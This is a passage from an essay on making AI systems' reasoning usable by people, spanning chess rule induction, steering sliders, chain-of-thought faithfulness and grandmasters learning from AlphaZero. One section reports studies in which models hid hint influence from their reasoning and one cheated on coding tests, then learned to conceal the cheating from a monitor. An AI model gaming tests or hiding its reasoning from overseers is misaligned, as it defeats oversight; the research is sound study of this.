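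Michie and Johnston also predicted that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable if designers carried on as before. That didn't happen. People use many systems they don't understand, and this causes little trouble when failures are rare or minor. The argument for making a system's reasoning easy to follow is stronger when failures are serious and supervisors are supposed to catch them.

### Rules built from an expert's examples

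If a system needs to work with human ideas, somebody has to supply them. In the early 1980s, programmers usually did this by interviewing experts and writing down their rules. Shapiro, whose doctoral research at Edinburgh was part of a project led by Michie, reports that one working rule per person per day counted as adequate progress. Experts had forgotten how they learned their trade and often couldn't describe their own reasoning. But they were good at choosing instructive examples for an apprentice, so Shapiro used a program that learned rules from examples.

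The program, Ross Quinlan's ID3, produces a decision tree, which is a series of questions leading to an answer. Shapiro's example is a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella. The first question is about the weather. If it is dry or blustery, the answer is no. If it is wet, the next question is whether you are sheltered, and if you are not, the last is whether you are already soaked. The answer is yes only if it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked.

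ID3 starts with a small set of examples and builds a tree that fits them. It then looks for other examples that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the set and builds a new tree, repeating this until the tree gets none wrong. Sometimes two examples have the same answers to every available question but require different decisions. No tree can separate these, so the expert has to suggest another question.

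For complicated problems, ID3 tended to produce decision trees that worked but made no sense to people. Shapiro addressed this with structured induction, in which an expert first divides the problem into named sub-problems and ID3 then learns a small tree for each. In the chess ending with king and pawn against king, for example, one sub-problem is whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board before the enemy king catches it. A tree higher up uses the answer as a single step, much as a player would.

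Shapiro's harder test was to determine whether White can win an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and rook, and White is to move. The chess masters Shapiro consulted didn't believe anyone could write complete, understandable rules for it. With examples from Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, Shapiro produced nine small trees on four levels. Together they classify all 209,718 legal positions correctly, so in this case making the rules readable didn't make them less accurate.

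The trees determine whether White can win but not which move to play, so they don't replace a table like Thompson's. People also had to design the sub-problems by hand. Structured induction can organize knowledge when an expert has useful concepts but can't state the rules that connect them, though it helps much less when nobody has the concepts.

### Testing whether readable rules help

Rules can look clear without helping the person reading them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards that Michie set for learning programs in 1988. A "weak" learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A "strong" learner must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An "ultra-strong" learner must teach its rules to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the data.

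Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to show that a program met the ultra-strong standard, so they tested a program themselves. To measure how understandable a set of rules was, they had people study it briefly and then apply it to new questions. Participants could not work out a relationship from examples alone, but they applied the program's definition of it correctly. Evidently, people can easily use some ideas that they would struggle to discover without a machine.

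The names of the concepts in a rule mattered too. Suppose a program defines X as *p* of Z if X is *q* of Y and Y is *q* of Z, where *q* covers both mothers and fathers. The definition is easy to understand once the reader realises that *q* means "parent" and *p* means "grandparent". But a program that invents *q* as a useful intermediate step doesn't label it "parent". In a separate experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that both unnamed concepts like this and the program's complexity affected how well people understood it.

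Correct explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others and were tested again. Everyone saw the right answers during practice, but half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from rules a program had learned.

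The explanations helped in positions that a player could win in two moves (*p* = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). The rule for these is to make a move that creates two threats while the opponent has none. Positions that take three moves to win require the player to make one threat, let the opponent block it, and then create two more. In these, people who received explanations did worse afterwards (*p* = 0.005). They had apparently learned only part of a correct rule, which was worse than working things out for themselves.

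Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One concerns how many possible rules a learner would have to consider:

number of possible rule sets = *mⁿ* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here *n* is the number of statements in the rule, *m* is the number of forms a statement can take, *p* is the number of basic concepts and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a statement. In this game *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so each extra statement multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are about a million possible rules with four statements, and about 34 billion with the seven needed for a three-move win.

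The other limit is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly. This would explain why explanations made no difference when a player could win immediately. Advice to complete a line of three saves no effort for someone who can already see the line.

The evidence for these limits is preliminary. Each group had only 29 people, whom the researchers had selected for middling scores on the first test. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues used written answers from the same study to estimate how many statements people could handle, so the study isn't an independent test of the formula. Still, the harm is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an accurate, readable explanation can't do harm.

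### Moves that a weaker partner can continue

A system that explains nothing can also be easy to work with if it leaves its partner in situations the partner can handle. Chess players often copy a move an engine recommends and then can't follow it up. The move may be best only if the player also finds the next five moves.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess programs built to take a weaker partner's skill into account. They played against Leela, a very strong engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their partners were copies of Maia, a program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) to match the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. Most of the experiments used a version of Maia that imitates players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

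In the "tag team" game, each side had a strong program and a copy of Maia, and a coin flip before every move decided which would play it. The two partners could not communicate with each other. In "hand and brain", the strong program named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the actual move.

For each candidate move, the best tag-team program, Expector, simulated the four possible combinations of strong and weak players over the next two turns. It used models of the other programs to do this, and chose the move with the highest average chance of winning. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance if the strong program plays the team's next turn but 40% if Maia does, while another gives 75% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 72.5%, so Expector would choose the second move, although the first is better if the strong program plays next.

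Expector scored 14% playing alone against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win. When each had a copy of Maia as its partner, Expector's team scored 66.5% against Leela's. Tree, a program that searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, scored 0.5% alone, but its team also beat Leela's in both games. A team of two copies of Maia lost to Leela's team, so weakness alone was not an advantage.

In the tag-team games, each of Expector's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But each move by Expector's partner lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Relative to Leela, Expector lost 0.21 points per move through its own play and gained 0.84 through its partner's.

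Some of that gain came from setting traps for Maia on the *other* team. This is legitimate in chess, but a doctor has no opposing team with a weak member to trick. The figures therefore overstate how much Expector would help a partner in ordinary cooperative work.

The partners were also all programs, and nobody tested whether human players would benefit. Hamade and colleagues did pair Expector with 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one player. Expector used only a general model of players with similar ratings, and its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. Programs designed for Maia lost when paired with a different kind of weak program that didn't play like a person. A compatible system needs a model of how its partner plays as well as how good the partner is.

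Hamade and colleagues propose treating a strong program's move as interpretable if a weaker player can continue effectively from it. This is easy to measure, but it is a weaker standard than Michie's. The weaker player can continue well without knowing why the move was good, and may still be unable to tell when the program has made a mistake.

### What it costs to be followed

Whether a compatible program is worth its weaker play depends on how often the partner has to act. If the average losses above stayed the same whatever the partner's share of the moves, Expector's team would come out ahead when

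0.84 × (partner's share) > 0.21 × (program's share)

or when the partner makes more than one move in five. The assumption is crude, and the true threshold for helping a partner is probably higher because of the traps. But the principle applies to other systems. An autopilot that hands over to a pilot once in a thousand flights should give up little in normal flight to suit her, unless the handovers are where people die.

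How much accuracy a system loses also depends on how the designer makes it easier to follow. Shapiro's trees remained completely accurate, whereas the prover that OpenAI trained to write checkable solutions lost some accuracy. Shapiro's problem was small enough for an expert to divide up, and there is no reason to expect systems in general to keep all their accuracy.

Some problems may have no compact description that people could use. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls these "ultra-complex" domains. Its possible example is the chess ending with two bishops against a queen, which has about 100 million positions. Michie and Hayes-Michie sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private.

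Failing to find a description is weak evidence that none exists. The grandmasters may just have lacked time. John Roycroft, a leading authority on endings, mastered part of a simpler ending, with two bishops against a knight, after studying it. The chess masters who doubted that anyone could write rules for Shapiro's ending were wrong.

There is also a theoretical reason for pessimism. Hamade and colleagues point out that evaluating positions in games is, in general, believed to lie outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If so, some winning positions have no short proof that they are winning. This concerns games in general, including versions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't settle whether a particular ending or medical problem has a simple description. But designers can't assume that a good explanation always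 exists.

Michie hoped that machines would invent the missing concepts and teach them to people. The 1988 project reported progress with two programs by Muggleton, DUCE and CIGOL, which formed intermediate concepts automatically. Researchers have since looked for new concepts inside AlphaZero.

### Reasoning written in words

Large language models seem to fit within the human window more easily, because many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can show a user how the system reached its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it includes whatever led to the answer, and readable text isn't always faithful.

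In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

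Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model given its reasoning caught the cheating much more often than one given only its actions. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. Training a system to produce reasoning that looks acceptable can therefore make that reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

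The language of a model's reasoning can also drift from normal usage. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to interpret. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) found that most of the leading models it tested were fairly easy to monitor through their reasoning, though not perfectly, and that more reinforcement learning had not made this materially worse. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but this takes more computing power.

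These studies mostly used AI models to read the reasoning, which is often hidden from users, as Astra's is. Reasoning meets Michie's ultra-strong standard if a person performs better after reading it. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, seeing the reasoning and verdict together helped people only when the verdict was right.

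## Working directly with what a model has learned

A chain of thought is text that a model produces for readers, and it can leave out what led to the answer. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) proposed that people should also be able to work directly with a model's internal representations, the numbers in which it encodes what it has learned.

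"Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" contrasts two ideas of what computers are for. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person asks the computer for an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. In "cognitive transformation", the computer gives a person new operations that become part of how they think. Descartes gave people such operations without a computer in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry as algebra. Photoshop did the same, since an experienced user can think of applying the clone stamp to a layer, which nobody could have thought of before such programs existed.

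When a system marks a tumour on a scan, the doctor is outsourcing the diagnosis, however well the system explains the mark. Another kind of tool might let her make the shadow denser or its edge sharper and see when the system's diagnosis changes. She would then learn which features of a scan affect the system's diagnosis, as well as its diagnosis of one patient.

### How the font tool makes a letter bold

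Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. A picture of one letter at 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. They used a neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web, that can draw a letter from only 40 numbers. Those 40 numbers give the font's position in the model's latent space, the space of internal numerical representations in which the model encodes its inputs. Changing them produces a different font, which may not resemble any single font in the training data.

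To make a new font bolder, the tool takes the positions of several bold fonts and several regular ones, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

bolding vector = (average of the bold fonts) − (average of the regular fonts)

It then adds some of this difference to the new font's position, and the network draws the result:

bolder font = (new font) + *s* × (bolding vector)

where *s* is the setting of a slider. Suppose the model used two numbers instead of 40, with bold fonts at (5, 4) and (7, 2) and regular ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 3) and (2, 2), so the bolding vector is (4, 1). A new font at (3, 6) moves to (7, 7) when *s* is 1 and to (5, 6.5) when *s* is 0.5. A negative *s* makes it lighter. (The real model keeps all its vectors the same length, so it needs a slightly more complicated form of addition.)

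The bolding vector is a concept vector, a direction in latent space that corresponds to one idea or property. Users can make their own by choosing examples, such as five to ten fonts with serifs and five to ten without. The subtraction cancels out properties that are equally common in both groups, but any other differences between the groups remain. If the second number in the example measured the width of the letters, the bold fonts would be wider on average, and the slider would widen every letter it made bolder.

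When professional designers make a letter bold, they keep its height the same and thicken some strokes much more than others. In the font Georgia, for example, bolding barely changes the left stroke of a capital A but greatly thickens the right one, on one side only. Adding pixels all round the letter's edges would make it taller and soon fill in the enclosed space at the top of the A. The font tool learned rules similar to the designers' from its examples, without anyone programming them. It lowers the bar of the A and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the space open and the letter legible.

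The results were crude. Strong bolding roughened the edges and erased the serifs, and many of the model's fonts had no tail on the capital Q. Carter and Nielsen also saw no reason why one vector should suit every font, since designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts differently.

### New ideas or old ones recombined

Carter and Nielsen asked whether a tool that limits its users to natural-looking fonts could lead to anything new. They thought such a tool was promising for everyday craft, which they described as largely a matter of competently recombining existing practices. They were less sure about work like Picasso's, which broke with existing principles. An image generator that perfectly reproduced the range of its training pictures could not directly produce an image based on new principles, because that image would be unlike anything in the training data.

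But Carter and Nielsen didn't think this settled the matter. Some artists were getting interesting results from imperfect generators, and an interface could include operations that deliberately leave the familiar region. A powerful enough model might also learn abstractions that people lack. They wondered whether someone exploring a model trained only on pre-cubist paintings could discover cubism, though they considered this beyond the models of 2017.

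In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Bret Victor (2017), an interface designer who had worked at Apple, objected to a draft's claim that the tool made the principle of preserving enclosed space available to the user. He asked whether the user got the principle or just the bold font. In his view, a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better understanding of the subject. He borrowed the computer scientist Alan Kay's comparison of a bicycle, which amplifies what the rider's body can do, with a car, which lets the muscles wither.

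Victor also thought that moving through a latent space was selecting rather than creating, and that the model had discarded most of what gives a font its meaning. He once used Optima in a design at Apple, and his boss objected that Apple was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. The pixels of 50,000 fonts do not contain such associations. He feared that people who relied on machines to discover principles would lose the ability to discover them themselves.

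Victor is right that using the slider doesn't require learning anything. The published essay acknowledges that the principle is only implicit in the model, and that a better tool would make it explicit. But someone who moves the slider back and forth can see the bar of the A move down and ask why, a question that a finished bold font doesn't prompt. To test whether people learn from this, a researcher could have them draw a bold A by hand before and after an hour with the tool, and ask a designer to compare the two drawings.

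The programmer Linus Lee, writing as thesephist in 2022, made a stronger claim for interfaces of this kind. He argued that interface design is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. He wrote that people without the right interface to a superhuman intelligence will be as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation. He thought that interfaces and notations supply the vocabulary through which people and machines stay aligned, and that chat and prompt-writing are not good enough.

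This argument is convincing for one part of alignment. A person who cannot express what she wants, or see how the system has interpreted it, will have trouble correcting the system. But a shared vocabulary doesn't make a system act on her wishes. The comparison with notation also relies on each symbol meaning the same thing to the person and the system, which is hard to ensure for a direction in latent space.

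### Sliders and brushes

Recent tools apply the idea to much larger models. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity down into a few active "features" from a long list. Researchers or another AI system then label each feature based on what it responds to or what it produces.

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes Paint With Ember, a canvas on which people paint with features of an image model. The model divides a picture into 256 patches, and the canvas changes the model's internal activity in the patches the user paints. The user can drag a boat across the scene, give it larger sails, or paint "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon. A feature for holding one's face in distress also works on monkeys, which raise their paws.

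The autoencoder's list has 10,240 features, and hundreds can be active in one picture, too many for anyone to adjust. Goodfire therefore groups them into bundles for each picture, and has found that three to eight bundles usually work best. Some things, such as a cat's head, were represented by a blend of several features rather than by any single one.

Other tools work on language models. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a dashboard that showed people a chatbot's internal estimates of their demographic characteristics and let them change an estimate and regenerate the answer. In 2024 Goodfire also promoted sliders for properties such as conciseness, which a developer could set differently for each group of customers. Goodfire has since deprecated that demonstration interface and its API, according to a notice added in February 2026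 to the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

The idea is less developed for scientific models. Goodfire has studied the features of Evo 2, a model of genomes, but it describes painting with molecules and exploring concepts across genomes only as possibilities.

### What users gained

There is little evidence that these tools improve people's work. Two studies, with 30 participants in total, compared sliders with ordinary prompting. Neither had independent judges rate the results, and neither used a system that was better than its users at a defined task.

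In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people ask a chatbot about gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. One version had a slider, for example from "budget" to "luxury", which added a concept vector to the model's internal activity, much as the font tool does. A second version set the vector's strength beforehand from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a third inferred it from their messages. In a fourth, people could only type what they wanted.

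The researchers measured how well the preferences expressed in the chatbot's answers matched those participants had stated beforehand. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider and 0.11 with typing alone, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With 14 participants, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a much stronger significance level, apparently because they counted each person's replies separately.

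The version with paired choices had the highest correlation, 0.59, but steering may not be the reason. The steering strength set in that version was almost unrelated to what the chatbot's answers expressed (0.04). One participant ended up with a strong budget setting by mistake and had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts, so typed corrections may have produced much of the match. Participants' ratings of satisfaction, control and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ significantly between versions, though each participant's favourite was one of the three with steering.

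The other study, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), tested a writing tool that creates its own sliders. The tool generates 30 drafts from the same prompt and finds up to three directions in which the model's internal activity varies most between them. A second model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality". Users can also type in a property, and the tool makes a slider for it by subtracting one average from another. Carter and Nielsen had expected better methods to replace this technique within a few years.

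Sixteen people revised five short texts with the sliders and five by typing instructions. Their median rating of mental demand on a seven-point scale was 2 with the sliders and 5 with typing, and they spent an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 with typing. Their median rating of their own success was 6 with both. But no one independently rated the texts, so participants may have accepted weaker ones because the sliders offered nothing better. Eight said they would use the sliders for their own writing, and eight said they would type. Several wanted to combine the two, which the full tool allows, but they were told to rely on the sliders in the slider condition.

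All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them. One person who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable could not find a word for it until the tool offered "Dissonance". This was closer to giving the person a new kind of edit than a finished answer.

A chatbot's list of suggestions might have done the same. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without trying the sliders. They found a similar share of each set useful, but 29% of DimSteer's names were both useful and unexpected, compared with 17% of Luna's.

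Short studies may also be the wrong test of a tool meant to change how people think. Carter and Nielsen point out that Richard Feynman's diagrams baffled physicists at a workshop in 1948, where Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra won immediate acclaim. A satisfaction survey at the workshop would have favoured Schwinger, though physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. This example is a reason to run longer studies, but it doesn't justify assuming that an unfamiliar interface will eventually prove useful.

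### When the label is wrong

The main danger is that a direction with a familiar name may not represent what the user thinks it does. In an early example from Carter and Nielsen, adding a "smile" vector to pictures of faces also made them look more feminine. More of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling, so the vector had captured gender as well as smiling. DimSteer's users noticed similar side effects. Asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral.

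A label can also be wrong about a feature's main effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most were chatbot-style statements about being only an AI. Normally, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. With the feature turned up to the highest setting, none did, although the label would lead a user to expect more. At half that setting, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent.

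The label described what activated the feature, but a slider's effect depends on what the feature causes, and the two can differ. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features chosen for what activates them are relatively poor at steering a model, even when they look relevant to the concept, and that features chosen for their effect on the output work much better. An interface should therefore test each slider before naming it and show examples of what happens at both ends, as DimSteer does. Thirteen of its 16 users also turned on a display of which words had changed.

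It is unknown how common complete reversals are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar switch of voice in a second small model, but a search through 50 of Qwen's features found no other coherent case. They also found that controls that are safe individually can be harmful when combined. Suppressing any one of three related features did not damage instructions for making soup or changing a tyre, but suppressing all three filled some of the instructions with meaningless placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes of about the same size.

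Even a correctly labelled feature is useful for steering a model only within a limited range of strengths. In 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and got mixed results, with steering succeeding only within a "sweet spot". dlouapre's *Eiffel Tower Llama* found this range to be small, and cites a 2025 comparison in which sparse autoencoders were among the least effective ways to steer a model towards a concept. For many purposes, typing an instruction may work better.

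People editing a font or a paragraph can usually cope with a badly labelled feature, because they can see the result and move the slider back. A chemist using a model that designs molecules better than she can couldn't judge the result by looking at it. If she turned up a feature labelled "binds to the target", she would need a laboratory test to tell whether the new molecule bound more strongly or only resembled molecules that do.

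Labelling is hardest where a model has learned something that people haven't. DimSteer's labelling model has to name every direction in one or two words. If a direction represents an idea that has no word, the user will see the nearest familiar word and have no reason to suspect there was anything new to learn.

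## Teaching people what the system has discovered

If a model has learned an idea that people have no word for, researchers can teach the idea through examples without naming it, much as a chess coach sets a student several puzzles on one theme. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

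AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of the system's internal representations nevertheless correspond to human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

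AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible sequences of moves and replies. Its search leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and of others it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is a reason behind a good plan, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in latent space. They therefore looked for a concept vector that scores the strong line at least as high as the weak one after every move:

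(concept vector) · (position in the strong line) ≥ (concept vector) · (position in the weak line)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. They took the passing vector whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

Suppose the network encoded each position in three numbers. After one move, the strong line is at (5, 3, 2) and the weak line at (4, 2, 4). After two moves, they are at (3, 1, 6) and (2, 2, 4). The first number is higher in the strong line both times, while each of the others is higher once and lower once. The simplest vector that separates the lines is (1, 0, 0), which uses the first number and ignores the rest. (The calculation also needs a minimum gap between the lines, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written.)

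Some plans work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the strong line with several weak ones that branched off at different moves, which helps exclude accidental differences. But one of the layers they searched encodes a position in 16,384 numbers, enough that some vector will separate almost any handful of positions by chance, so most of the work was deciding which vectors to keep.

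### Keeping what is new and learnable

Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. This directed the search towards ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

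Students trained on positions that illustrate a concept learned it faster than students trained on random positions. But they also improved more on random positions, so they may have become better at chess in general as well as learning the concept.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers built two sets of basic directions, one from AlphaZero's games and one from grandmasters' games, and checked how accurately a combination of directions from each set could reproduce the concept vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set reproduced the vector more accurately at every number of directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

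"New" here means poorly represented in human games as AlphaZero encodes them, so a grandmaster might know a "new" idea well but rarely get the chance to play it. But there is some evidence that AlphaZero's games contain more for people to learn. In the layer that encodes each position as 16,384 numbers, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

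### Four grandmasters

The players in the study included current and former world champions. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts in three phases. In the first, they solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

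| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, apparently by counting 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

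One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king less well protected. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth a third less, and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

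All four players improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if a gain and a loss were equally likely. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't give one below about 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.32, but less strongly.

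The cause of the gain is less clear. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for surprising moves, regardless of the concept being taught. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players who routinely search for hidden ideas are less susceptible to this effect. They could have tested for it by showing some players equally difficult AlphaZero positions from unrelated concepts. They made a similar comparison for the student networks but not for the players. They also did not test whether the players remembered the ideas later or used them in games.

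The study also falls short of Michie's ultra-strong standard, because the method doesn't put AlphaZero's ideas into words or rules. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would refute an idea it rejected. That would probably teach more than a single recommended line, since the player's own mistake is often what needs explaining.

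### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within two years professionals could train with superhuman programs at home. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, comparing players before and after an event the researchers didn't control.

The best-known move of the match was Move 37 of the second game, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players suspected that the operator had made a mistake. He says the idea is now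 part of ordinary Go knowledge. He also describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

Adopting a program's moves isn't the same as playing better. To measure improvement, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the player's:

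decision quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

One measure of move quality in Go compares a player's move with KataGo's. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' decisions, cites work on Go by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free engine's release. The gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

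Two points per move is a lot in a game where a player makes about a hundred moves, though the points don't simply add up. KataGo's evaluations aren't neutral, since it resembles the programs that professionals now train with. A player who learns to choose the moves it rates highly will score better even where the choice doesn't affect the result. Still, KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so most of the measured improvement is probably real.

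### Seeing the move and seeing the evaluation

Professional Go players did not immediately learn much from AlphaGo's victory, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). Shin, Kim and Kim examined about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and measured the gap in winning chances between a Go program's move and the player's. The gap averaged 3.5 percentage points.

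From March 2016, players could study the moves that AlphaGo had made. From October 2017, they could also run open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which showed the estimated chance of winning in any position, how much a different move would change it, and how the game might continue. Observing AlphaGo's moves alone brought no meaningful improvement, but players' moves improved after the open-source programs became available.

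Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning to learn from it. But the programs displayed a winning chance and a list of moves, which is hardly reasoning because it doesn't explain why a move is good. This display is closer to what helped people most in the fact-checking experiments, where readers got search results and quotations and drew their own conclusions. A player can try the move she would have made, watch her estimated winning chance fall from 55% to 48%, and follow the replies until she sees what she missed.

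But players could also use Leela Zero to analyze any position, including those from games they had just lost, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. Professionals might have learned almost as much from an engine that showed only its recommended moves, without evaluations. They also had 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas before Leela Zero appeared, so some of the later improvement could be a delayed effect of AlphaGo. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give two groups the same engine and hide the evaluations from one of them.

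### What the dates can't prove

Other changes in the same years could explain the improvement, such as professionals playing more online or a new generation training harder. Shin and colleagues' 2023 analysis allowed for stable differences between players, so the improvement isn't just the result of stronger players replacing weaker ones who retired. But that adjustment can't remove the effect of a change that affected everyone, and the paper leaves open whether AI caused the improvement.

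A different measure shows how misleading a single date can be. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the unresolved parts of a position depend on one another. The researchers divided the board into groups of stones and contested areas, added a stone at random, and used KataGo to see how the expected ownership of each part changed. They linked parts that tended to change together, with stronger links between parts that were close to each other.

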